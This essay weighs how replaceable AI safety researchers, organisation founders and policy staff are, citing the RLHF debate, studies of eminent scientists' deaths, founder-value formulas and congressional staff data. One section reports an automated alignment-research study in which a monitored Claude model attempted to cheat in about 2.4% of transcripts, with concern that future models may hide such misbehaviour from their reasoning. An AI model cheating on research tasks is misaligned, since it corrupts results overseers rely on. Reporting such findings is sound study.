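Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons or ratings of an AI system's outputs to train the system to produce more of the kinds they prefer. AI companies later used it to turn language models into helpful chatbots. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and gave his view of what his work had changed in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong.

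He had first written about the idea in 2015. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in AI safety, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems that would remain if it worked. He wanted to show that it worked so people would start on those problems. The first project went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and in 2018 started a larger team to apply the method to language models. That team finished its first project in 2019.

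OpenAI had no trouble replacing the team's leaders. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and Jan Leike took over when Christiano left at the start of 2021. But these successors inherited a working method and a team, so their appointments are weak evidence of whether anyone else would have started the research.

In the comments under his post, Christiano wrote that someone was certain to develop RLHF eventually. He thought developing it earlier was valuable, both to start on the next problem and to steer people towards a cleaner method.

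He didn't say how much earlier, but one to three years seems a reasonable rough estimate. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make language models follow instructions once OpenAI had released GPT-3 in mid-2020. Irving's team took one to two years to finish its first language-model project. If nobody had started until GPT-3 came out, and the work had taken as long, it would have finished between mid-2021 and mid-2022, two or three years later than it did. Better models and more money would probably have shortened the work, and someone might have started before 2020. The difference could be less than a year if another team at OpenAI had soon had the same idea.

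### Whether the work sped up dangerous AI

Some of Christiano's critics thought his work was harmful because it was far from replaceable: RLHF had made AI more profitable and brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, and that as it mattered more, it became more certain that others would have developed it anyway. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI had put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI progress but not the top 10. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

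One commenter thought this far too low. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and the commenter believed RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. The only other company focused on making AI more capable that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The commenter counted a year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it was closer to two and a half, which strengthens the point because competitors had even more time to develop RLHF if it was so obviously going to appear.

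Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, worked as a conversation, and came out before people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training it to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 that learned from highly rated answers and a later one that used reinforcement learning. In comparisons Christiano had seen, the later one was only modestly better.

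The commenter pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which they considered unfit to sell because it behaved so badly in early 2023. Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF, though that was an outsider's inference. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, in which case it doesn't show how well the alternative to RLHF could have worked.

They also disagreed about who would have stepped in. Christiano said John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. The commenter replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if Christiano had argued that the work was commercially dangerous. Teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano would be a better test. This seems right, because a colleague who shares your ideas could well replace you if you left, but would be much less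 likely to do the same work if you had never had the ideas.

Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing on how much ChatGPT had increased investment in AI. The commenter estimated the increase at $10 billion. Christiano thought this unreasonable until he learned that the commenter was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, which made it an increase of 2% to 5%. He then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had the effect of one to four weeks of progress towards powerful AI, while the commenter estimated eight to 16 weeks. The commenter attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would attribute much less than half of his own figure to RLHF, because he thought another method would have worked nearly as well.

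### A long head start

The sparse autoencoder groups had rivals within weeks, while Christiano seems to have had few in 2017. It is hard to show that nobody else was close, because a group that loses a race often drops its project and leaves no public record of how close it was.

Gregor Mendel is an example from outside AI. He published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and botanists did not report the same patterns again until 1900. Judged by how close anyone else was to the discovery, he was almost irreplaceable. But he advanced genetics by much less than 34 years, because hardly anyone noticed his paper until others had repeated the work.

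Part of Christiano's head start may have been wasted in a similar way. The argument against his impact that he found most convincing was that most follow-up work on RLHF hadn't gone well with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to have started working only with later ones. He had expected more ambitious techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. Researchers could have waited until others developed RLHF anyway and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models.

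An early result does the most good when other people can build on it straight away. If the one to three years gained ended before follow-up work became possible, they did little to help that work, although the team also learned how to put such methods into practice.

### When eminent scientists die

Economists have measured the effects of losing researchers more systematically in medicine and biology. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) used funding, citations, patents and prizes to identify 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Because nobody could have prepared for these deaths, they probably caused any change that followed in the work of the scientists' colleagues.

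The researchers then compared the collaborators in 5,267 collaborator-star pairs with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. The quality-adjusted publication output of the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. Each star had 47 collaborators on average, so the collaborators' combined loss was roughly the output of two to four people, in addition to the loss of the star's own output.

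The fall was larger for people who worked on topics similar to the star's, and for collaborators of the most cited stars. It was no larger when the star was well connected to the main government funder. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the fall came from losing an irreplaceable source of ideas rather than a powerful friend.

A loss to a scientist's collaborators is not necessarily a loss to the field. A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), covers 452 eminent life scientists who died, suddenly or not, while still active. The researchers used software that groups papers by content to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and matched them with 31,142 subfields of living stars.

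After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% compared with the matched subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes roughly add up as follows:

(0.11 × −20.7%) + (0.89 × 8.6%) = +5.4%

This is close to the overall rise of 5.2% that the study estimated directly, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The rise among other scientists was gradual, and five years after the death it fully offset the collaborators' decline.

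Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. These newcomers worked on the subfield's usual topics but drew on different and more recent research, and mostly didn't build on the star's papers. Few of the stars had been in a position to block newcomers, so Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

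This suggests that a subfield can replace an eminent person's contribution in quantity, and perhaps improve on it, without producing the same results. The study left the star's own papers out of its counts, so the 5.2% doesn't show that the subfield as a whole produced more than it would have if the star had lived.

These numbers may not apply directly to AI safety. The 2019 study warns against applying its findings to fields where people collaborate differently. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many with laboratories and grants they could use to study a neighbouring topic, while AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Machine learning researchers could enter the field as outsiders did in the study, but many would first need a reason to care about the problem.

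The studies also concern the top few percent of a profession, so they don't measure the loss of a typical researcher, let alone a fellow on a first project. A junior researcher presumably supplies fewer ideas to colleagues, so the lasting loss to collaborators should be smaller. For the few people who shape how everyone else in AI safety works, the most relevant finding may be that a subfield took about five years to recover, because five years could be a long time in AI.

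### What researchers say they would have done

For most people who work on AI safety, there is no rival paper or economist's study to measure the effect of their absence, so the usual evidence is their own account. Julian Hazell, for example, thinks he would have gone into AI governance more slowly without his grant and fellowship. If the delay were a year, the help would account for about 3% of a thirty-year career, or 20% if only the next five years matter.

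People can't observe what they would have done without the programme, and their answers are biased in predictable ways. Alumni feel grateful to the programme and may know that its funder will read their answers, so they may overstate its effect. People who left the field are less likely to respond, and rejected applicants usually aren't asked. Some alumni understate the effect, since someone who is now committed to AI safety may find it hard to imagine that one rejection could have put them off.

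Respondents to the 2023 survey that Bergal cites could each name four influences, so a funder who added up the careers that every programme claimed to have influenced might count the same career four times.

The RLHF debate is an example of people judging the same work by different standards. The commenter who disagreed with Christiano complained that people had defended work on RLHF as something that probably wouldn't happen without them, which made its benefits look large. If so, most of its harms wouldn't have happened without them either. Another commenter argued that the work made no difference if others would have done it regardless, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters even when others would eventually have done it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That answers the dilemma, but a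 researcher who makes this reply should assume the work happened sooner by the same amount when estimating its benefits and its harms.

A programme could get better evidence by tracking applicants it narrowly rejected. Suppose 80% of its fellows work in AI safety two years later, compared with 60% of those who just missed a place. The programme probably kept about 20% of its fellows in the field, even if nearly all of them say it changed their lives. This comparison would measure only the programme's effect on the people it chose. A fellow would add less to the field by taking a place than the programme does by training them, because whoever would otherwise have had the place would have benefited too.

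### When time is short

Someone who thinks dangerous AI may arrive within a few years could object that eventual discovery hardly matters. A safety method that someone else would have found in 2035 is useless if people need it in 2029. By this reasoning, researchers are much less replaceable than the history of science suggests.

The size of this effect depends on the delay. Suppose a result will be useful for a limited number of months, and that a rival who hasn't found it yet is equally likely to do so in each month. If the rival takes m months on average and there are T months left, then:

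useful months gained = m × (1 − e^(−T/m))

Dividing by T gives the share of the result's usefulness that depends on the first discoverer.

| Time left | Share if a rival takes one month on average | Share if a rival takes a year on average | Chance that the one-year rival would be too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 3 years | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| 1 year | 8% | 63% | 37% |
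| 6 months | 17% | 79% | 61% |

The objection is strong for results that would otherwise have been delayed as long as RLHF, but weak for results like the sparse autoencoder papers. When a rival is a few weeks behind, most of a result's usefulness doesn't depend on the first group, even if only six months remain.

The shares rise partly because the total shrinks. With the one-year rival, the first discoverer gains 12 useful months if there are ten years left but fewer than five if there are six months left. A short deadline makes the researcher more important only if a month near the deadline is worth more than an earlier one. Christiano gives a reason to think it is. He expects most of the effective safety work to come when people work with systems much closer to posing a risk, because only then can they study realistic versions of the failures they fear. A tool that arrives a month earlier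 during that period helps more people work on more relevant problems than the same tool would have in 2017.

A short deadline also reduces the value of slow research. A project that takes three years to produce anything is worth nothing if only two years are left, however irreplaceable the researcher.

### When the next-best candidate is an AI system

By 2026, the next-best candidate for some research tasks was an AI model. In August, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study that Chen, Wen and Kirchner did in its fellowship programme. In the study, Anthropic's model Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and violations of privacy.

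Claude worked on one problem at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model, tested it on public benchmarks, and then tried again. A monitoring system read every proposed method before Claude ran it. The study scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, so raising a model from 60 to 90 out of 100 would count as 75%. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

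Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on.

Anthropic also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods, and Claude outscored them. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

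Anthropic said this wasn't much of a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. In one run on deception, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts. Even with no difference in skill, the best of 150 independent attempts would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average one, and Claude could also learn from each failure. The results show that Claude with many attempts beat people with one. A fairer test would give people the same chance to run experiments, though this would take far more of their time, and saving that time is a real advantage of using Claude. Anthropic saw the results more as support for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

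In a further test, a Claude model worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours the weaker model closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

AI systems could most easily replace Iterators, the researchers who mainly run experiments. Hiring one person instead of another leaves the second free to work elsewhere, but taking a task away from Claude frees only computing time, because other copies can already work on other tasks if someone pays for them. If a person would do 100 units of good by improving a benchmark score, and Claude would certainly do 85 in their place, the person adds about 15 units plus the value of using the computing time elsewhere.

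A researcher who leaves the benchmarks to Claude may have much better things to do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' report on an earlier experiment, says there were many more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. If so, the researcher can take up a direction that nobody else was following. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a post about the same experiment, asks whether AI can help safety research keep up with AI systems that already contribute to building their successors.

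Claude mostly refined published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposed methods relied on one known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The study covered only failures that already had benchmarks, and Anthropic noted that some failures may be too rare or too new to have one. Anthropic also said it hadn't tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

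The work also needed checking. Anthropic had another Claude model read about 1,600 transcripts of the research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because misbehaviour by the model doing the research still tended to show in its written reasoning, but warned that this might not be true of future models.

Someone who builds a test for a failure that nobody can yet measure is probably much harder to replace than someone who improves scores on an existing test. Suppose the new test would do 100 units of good, and there is a 20% chance that another person or an AI system would otherwise produce one worth 70 units in time to matter. Building it then adds 100 − (0.2 × 70) = 86 units, before subtracting the good the researcher could have done elsewhere.

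## How replaceable founders of AI safety organisations were

When a researcher turns down a job, the employer can offer it to the runner-up, but when someone decides not to start an organisation, there is usually nobody waiting to start it instead. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, for example, now works with more than 40 governments to reduce lead poisoning. Samantha Kagel, who runs the incubator that helped launch it, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) that very few people were working on lead when her organisation first looked into the problem. Without the project's founders, much of this work might have started years later.

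But founders need staff and money that could have gone to something else. Kagel's incubator, Ambitious Impact, trains people to start charities through its main programme, Charity Entrepreneurship. It warns founders who hire and raise money only within effective altruism that they have to compare their results with what those workers and donations would otherwise have achieved.

### The staff and money a founder draws in

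The formula for job offers works for founders if it includes these costs. Suppose you are thinking of starting an organisation, and let:

- V be the good the organisation would do
- A be the good you would do otherwise
- C be the good its staff and money would do elsewhere
- p be the chance that, if you didn't start it, somebody else would start a similar one with the same staff and money
- V2 be the good that the other founder's organisation would do
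- F be the good the other founder would do if you went first

If you go ahead, the world gets V from your organisation and F from the other founder. If you don't, it gets A from you, plus V2 with probability p, or C and F with probability 1 − p. Subtracting gives:

what founding adds = V − A − C − p(V2 − C − F)

The table takes V as 100, V2 as 80, and A and F as 10 each.

| Good the staff and money would do elsewhere (C) | No other founder (p = 0) | Even chance of one (p = 0.5) | Certain to be one (p = 1) |
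|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

If the staff and money would have done a lot of good elsewhere, the founder adds little even with no competitor. If they would have achieved almost nothing elsewhere, the founder's value depends mainly on whether somebody else would have used them. If somebody else certainly would have, C drops out, because the other organisation would have used the same people and grants.

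Where the money comes from can therefore matter as much as what the organisation does. Suppose a new charity is 1.5 times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation and raises $1 million. If the donors would otherwise have given that money to the foundation, the charity adds only as much good as another $500,000 for bed nets. If they would have spent it on themselves, it adds as much as $1.5 million for bed nets. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, a 2025 forum post, argues that more altruists should start companies because donors who share their values already spend money reasonably well and ordinary investors don't. One commenter guessed that raising a dollar from another foundation might add five to ten times as much good as raising one from GiveWell.

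### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that C was small in AI safety. He was writing in September 2023, a few months after starting Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo was still in its first hiring round, and he thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations. Other employers and training programmes were also turning away many good candidates. If nobody hired them, most would contribute nothing to AI safety, and some might join company teams that make AI more capable. He therefore thought little would be lost by funding new organisations, even if more than half of them failed.

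He guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The low figure was for people who could do useful work within a month, and the high one included those who would need up to six months and good mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for the estimate and that, as a founder, he was biased.

Hobbhahn also argued from the size of the problem. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time in the field, and compared AI safety with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000. The field would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach that size. He thought existing organisations could manage tenfold growth every four years, but he wanted the field to grow that much every two years.

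The field grew much more slowly than either. By McAleese's count, it nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Tenfold growth every four years would have multiplied it by 5.6, and tenfold growth every two years by 32. Old and new organisations together grew more slowly than Hobbhahn expected the old ones alone to grow.

One objection was that the field lacked people with good research plans. He replied that people can learn to lead research, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. One critic thought this would steer new groups away from neglected problems, which seems right. Two groups with the same plan do less good than two with different plans, although repeating others' work may still train people to lead.

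Others told Hobbhahn that the real shortage was of mentors. He agreed that it was serious, but argued that some juniors would already make decent mentors, and that many capable mentors worked at big AI companies where they had little reason to take on newcomers. The employers Teichman interviewed two years later were still short of supervisors. A new organisation eases that shortage only if its founder can supervise people who would otherwise have no supervisor. If it hires its senior staff from another safety group, C is large.

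He was less worried about operations staff. Before starting Apollo, he had expected trouble finding them, but he found plenty of good candidates. Some people thought that a few brilliant researchers would do most of the useful work, and he replied that nobody could identify those researchers in advance.

Existing organisations could in principle have hired the rejected applicants instead. One commenter used to prefer this, but after asking people at several of these organisations why they didn't do it, concluded that growth was harder than it looked. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and a mistake by one team hurts the reputation of the others. Another reader preferred new teams inside existing bodies, because each independent organisation adds another place where dangerous information could leak.

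Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical safety research, replied that the funder set a higher bar for paying somebody to start an organisation than for funding the same person's PhD or career change. In its experience, new organisations often brought complications, particularly when the founders were young. Her team was also too small to assess all the plausible proposals, so some promising founders may have gone without money in 2023.

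### Organisations with similar founders nearby

Two other organisations worked in the same area as Apollo. METR, which began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Apollo launched that May, and the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November. METR mostly measured how much models could do on their own, while Apollo concentrated on whether they would deceive people. If Hobbhahn had done something else, METR or the institute would probably have started testing for deception within a year or two, though this is a guess.

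This resembles the two sparse autoencoder papers, which appeared within weeks of each other. A second paper on an already published method adds little, but a second organisation still provides jobs, and its staff can run tests that the first organisation's staff have no time for.

Suppose 100 qualified people want to test AI models, and three organisations can each employ 20 of them. If one of the three had never started, 20 fewer people would have such jobs, so its founder added 20 jobs. If only 40 people were qualified, the other two organisations could have hired them all, and the third founder would have added no jobs. Several organisations starting at once may therefore mean that each founder was replaceable, or that there was more work than any one of them could do. Apollo's queue of good applicants suggests the second explanation for 2023.

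The answer changes if a shortage of supervisors limits the number of posts. If each organisation needs four supervisors and there are only eight, a third organisation must take some from the other two, however many juniors apply. Its founder then adds posts to the field only by bringing in a supervisor from outside it or by training one.

Redwood Research, which Shlegeris runs, had fewer close equivalents. It tried to expand fairly quickly and then shrank, which some people in the field took as a reason to be careful about new organisations. Hobbhahn disagreed. He thought Redwood had, at worst, produced many talented researchers through its work and training programmes, and at best had also done valuable research. If he is right, the formula undervalues organisations like Redwood, because it counts the staff's time against them but leaves out what the staff learned and took to their next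 jobs.

Redwood later developed much of the thinking on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. By 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS was listing control among the research directions that could usefully absorb many more people. A founder who opens up a new kind of work can create jobs at other organisations, which makes up for some of the people they hire away.

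### What another founder might have done with MATS

Many organisations now run fellowships like those at MATS, so somebody else might have started one. The other fellowships didn't leave MATS short of applicants, so there was evidently room for all of them. Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Among those who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%. It also went from accepting every mentor who applied to accepting 27%.

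A different founder might have trained different people. A critic in the comments complained that the quality of MATS fellows had fallen, and that by the end of a programme half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Another commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the hardest technical problems. Kidd rejected the first claim, saying that measures of fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, but agreed that the programme had moved from theory towards experiments. Whether or not that was a good decision, another founder might not have made it, and Kidd's choices may have mattered more than whether a fellowship existed at all.

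Kidd also thinks he would have struggled to help MATS grow without the contacts he made at a workshop that another organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran in the winter of 2021–22. If a founder claims all of an organisation's impact, the people who made the introductions can often claim it too.

### Two organisations that closed

The Center for AI Policy started in Washington in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws, and told officials openly that it was worried about human extinction. Thomas Larsen was its first chief executive. By 2025, its former legislative director, Jason Green-Lowe, was running it. The organisation survived the change of leader but depended on grants, and it announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was closing after two years for lack of money.

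The gap seems to have stayed at least partly open. Other groups kept lobbying for safety measures, but a former employee knew of none that was still drafting laws as ambitious as the centre's. Several people liked the idea of a successor. The lack of a replacement suggests that most of the centre's work would not have happened without it, but doesn't show that the work was valuable. The same former employee thought that the centre had hired too quickly and put some staff in the wrong jobs, and that its impact was unknown.

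A failed organisation can also make things harder for the next one. When Green-Lowe appealed for money, he warned that closing would damage the centre's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard. He had an obvious reason to stress this, but the harm is real. A founder who lobbies for two years and then shuts down may leave a successor worse off than if nobody had tried.

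Arkose, which closed in 2025, tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals in safety research. Its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Straight after the call, 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those said it had sped up their involvement. That is about 41% of everyone who had a call, and what people say straight after a call is weak evidence that they changed careers.

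Arkose had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work. They refused with little or no explanation, and its staff could only guess why. One possible reason was that a clumsy approach might put experienced researchers off the subject. A commenter on Arkose's closure didn't think any other organisation was doing the same thing. Later that year, employers told Teichman that they lacked senior people, the group Arkose had been trying to reach.

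### Founders or funders

By late 2025, Kidd thought that founders and training programmes were the main limits on the field's growth. Mentor applications to MATS were growing by 50% a year and fellow applications even faster, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. At that rate, the field would be about six times larger in eight years. He wanted it to be 10 to 100 times larger, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year.

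Kidd attributed this partly to temperament, since people who worry about AI catastrophes tend to be sceptical and careful, while people who start companies tend to like risk. He also said that research brought more status and better pay. He calls these "hot takes" that he couldn't support as well as he would have liked, and he acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder himself.

The critic who had attacked the quality of MATS fellows agreed that more people should start organisations, but disagreed with Kidd's reason. The critic argued that large employers such as Anthropic could absorb plenty of talent if growth was all that mattered. The field needed founders with good judgement about AI risk, because no market would punish a useless nonprofit, and young founders without that judgement might end up selling training material to AI companies. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such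 companies to come out of AI safety, against roughly 150 organisations that promoted safety. This shows that few founders ended up in that business, but it doesn't show that the 150 organisations were useful.

Another difficulty is that many of the successful founders Kidd names, including Shlegeris, Hobbhahn and METR's Beth Barnes, do a lot of research themselves. People like them are also the ones who could supervise juniors at an existing organisation, so their A is high. Bergal's proposal that marginal hires should leave to start organisations makes most sense for people who are good at running things and whose employer could easily replace them.

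Incubators aim to make founders less scarce. Kidd lists six that understand AI safety, including Halcyon Futures, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, and complains that incubators arrived late. He credits Halcyon with helping to launch at least seven organisations, including the interpretability company Goodfire.

An incubator can also make an individual founder more replaceable. Ambitious Impact chooses an idea first and then looks for founders, so there may be a runner-up after all. Its founders take an eight-week course, find a partner and pitch to a network of donors, and about 85% of them get first-year funding. Joey Savoie, who then ran it, wrote in *The current limiting factor for new charities* (2024) that it had long been short of suitable founders, but that he now expected early funding to be the main limit. It had launched about five charities a year in 2021 and 2022 and eight in 2023,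 without lowering its standards.

Savoie was writing mainly about global health and animal charities. AI safety had much more money by 2025, yet Arkose and the Center for AI Policy closed that year because they couldn't raise enough. People who say the field lacks founders presumably mean founders whom its few large funders trust. Another person willing to start an organisation adds nothing if neither those funders nor anyone else will back them.

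### Putting a number on a founder

Ambitious Impact has gone furthest in estimating founders' impact. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Summary of our charities' impact* estimates that an average co-founder does as much good as someone who donates about $380,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities. In mid-2023, the estimate ranged from $338,000 to $414,000, after subtracting what the founder would have achieved in another high-impact job.

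The incubator estimates how much good each charity does per dollar using the charity's figures, the incubator's own, and those of outside funders and researchers, and discounts the less reliable ones. Kagel adds that it conservatively allows for what the staff and money could have done elsewhere. The incubator doesn't publish the full calculation alongside the headline figure, which appears on a page encouraging people to apply.

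According to the same page, the best third of founders achieve four times the average of $380,000, or $1.52 million a year. Taken literally, the two figures are hard to reconcile. If the other two thirds added nothing, the overall average would be about $507,000. For it to be $380,000, they would have to do worse than their alternatives by an average of $190,000 a year. More likely, "average" here means a typical founder, or the two figures use different methods. The incubator warns readers to treat them as very rough guesses.

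Asked in October 2024 how much money would be worth as much as one more founder, Savoie suggested about $1 million a year in donations to the incubator's charities. Starting a charity cost about $150,000, its seed grant was another $150,000, and it might then need $300,000 a year for three more years. He thought the $900,000 for those later years was a bigger obstacle than the start-up costs, but he didn't explain how he got from these costs to $1 million every year. He thought the figure might be half as large for animal charities, twice as large for global health, and four times as large for organisations that support the effective altruism movement.

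Vasco Grilo, who had asked the question, then asked whether the $1 million compared a founder with having no one in their place or with the best rejected applicant. If that applicant was worth $500,000, the founder would add only $500,000. Savoie answered that the right comparison was with having no one, because the incubator wouldn't accept the next-best applicant.

This is threshold hiring, and Christiano's objection to Kuhn applies here too. Savoie had also written that the incubator had, if anything, slightly raised its bar as applications improved, so the best person it rejected in 2024 might have got in a few years earlier. If a founder had withdrawn, the incubator could have filled the place by lowering its bar.

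A commenter on *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* used a third method while choosing between two jobs, one of them at a charity from the incubator. He estimated that such a charity's lifetime funding had a median of $1.4 million and a mean of $20 million, and gave it a 30% chance of winning over a major funder. From these figures he got a median of roughly $500,000 and a mean of $6 million. The mean is 12 times the median because a few charities raise very large sums, so most founders would raise much less than the mean.

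His model treats a dollar a charity spends as equal to a dollar somebody donates. Other readers pointed out that much of the money would otherwise have gone to other good charities, so he had set C to zero in the formula. He accepted this as a reasonable correction, but thought his own charity was unlikely to displace much funding if it succeeded.

| Estimate | What it measures | Value of a founder | Main weakness |
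|---|---|---|---|
| Charity Entrepreneurship | Good done by its charities, per co-founder | About $380,000 a year | Relies partly on the charities' own figures |
| Savoie | Donations worth as much as one more founder | About $1 million a year | Compares the founder with nobody |
| Commenter's model | Money a charity raises in its lifetime | $500,000 (median) or $6 million (mean) in total | Ignores where the money would have gone |

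Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for AI safety founders. Charities that treat premature babies can count lives saved, and Kagel can tell fairly soon when one isn't working. About a quarter of her organisations close within two years, and she thinks more of them should. An AI safety group has no such measure, so a founder with little impact can keep good staff and grants for much longer. C then grows every year while V remains unknown. Ambitious Impact is unlikely to fill this gap soon, since the next round of its charity programme, starting in February 2027, is only for animal charities.

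## How replaceable AI policy staff were

Unlike a founder, who can add posts to a field, someone who joins a congressional office usually takes a post that would have existed anyway. Each member of the US House of Representatives may employ at most 18 full-time staff on a fixed budget, according to *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025), a working paper on the people who draft the House's bills. The average staffer earns just under $45,000 a year and leaves Congress after little more than two years. Members are therefore always hiring, and they usually give priority to people who have already worked in Congress.

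As in a profession with a capped number of places, an extra applicant for a policy post adds no jobs. But policy staff have some choice about what to work on, and an equally able runner-up with no interest in AI risk might spend the same two years on farm subsidies. If the runner-up is hired, the amount of work on AI risk may fall to almost nothing.

### The same number of staff with different priorities

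The formula for job offers can show how much this is worth. Suppose you care most about AI risk and are offered a job covering technology policy in a House office. By your own standards, a year in the job would do 100 units of good if spent entirely on AI risk and 20 if spent on the office's other business. If you declined, the runner-up would certainly take the job and work only on that other business. Without the job, you would do 30 units of good elsewhere and the runner-up would do 5. If you could work on whatever you liked in the job, accepting would add 100 − 30 − (20 − 5) = 55 units.

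If the runner-up shared your priorities, would do 90 units in the post and could do 40 elsewhere, accepting would add only 20.

However, no member's staff can work on whatever they like. The table still assumes that the runner-up isn't interested in AI, but varies how much of your time you control.

| Share of your time that you control | Good you would do in the post | What accepting adds |
|---|---|---|
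| 100% | 100 | 55 |
| 50% | 60 | 15 |
| 20% | 36 | −9 |

You break even at about 31%. Below that, you would do more good in your other job, even though nobody else in the office would work on AI risk.

The runner-up might also oppose your goals. If they would do 20 units of harm in the post by your standards, accepting it with full control of your time adds 95 units. Someone with the opposite view of AI regulation could do the same calculation and conclude that they urgently needed to keep you out.

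Some people avoid the fixed headcount by creating a post. In Schneider's interview *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy says he has invented some version of every job he has had. He got one fellowship by telling the government that he could come and work there if it gave him the fellowship. The chance that somebody else would have filled such a post is close to zero. However, Garg is describing his own successes, and people whose proposals failed don't usually give interviews about them.

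### What congressional staff change

The example assumes that a staffer's choices affect what Congress does. Some political scientists have seen staff as little more than extensions of the member who employs them, while others think staff have considerable independent influence.

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, looked at staff who moved from one member's office to another's. If staff matter, two members who have employed the same person should behave more alike than their party, district and seniority would predict. Using employment records from 1993 to 2010, they linked members who had shared staff in the current Congress or the previous two, and estimated:

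member's score = (effect of party, seniority and so on) + ρ × (average score of linked members) + error

If shared staff make no difference, ρ (rho) should be zero. The paper estimated ρ for two scores. One measures legislative effectiveness, which rises with the number and importance of a member's bills and how far they advance. The other places members on a left-right scale based on their votes. The paper also defined links between members in two ways, by shared senior staff, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and by shared policy staff, such as legislative assistants.

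| Estimate of ρ (95% interval) | Links through senior staff | Links through senior or policy staff |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative effectiveness | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) |
| Voting | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Senior staff seem to carry effectiveness from one office to the next, and policy staff seem to carry some influence on votes, but both effects are small. If a member's linked colleagues scored one point higher for effectiveness (the average score is about one), the member would score 0.043 points higher.

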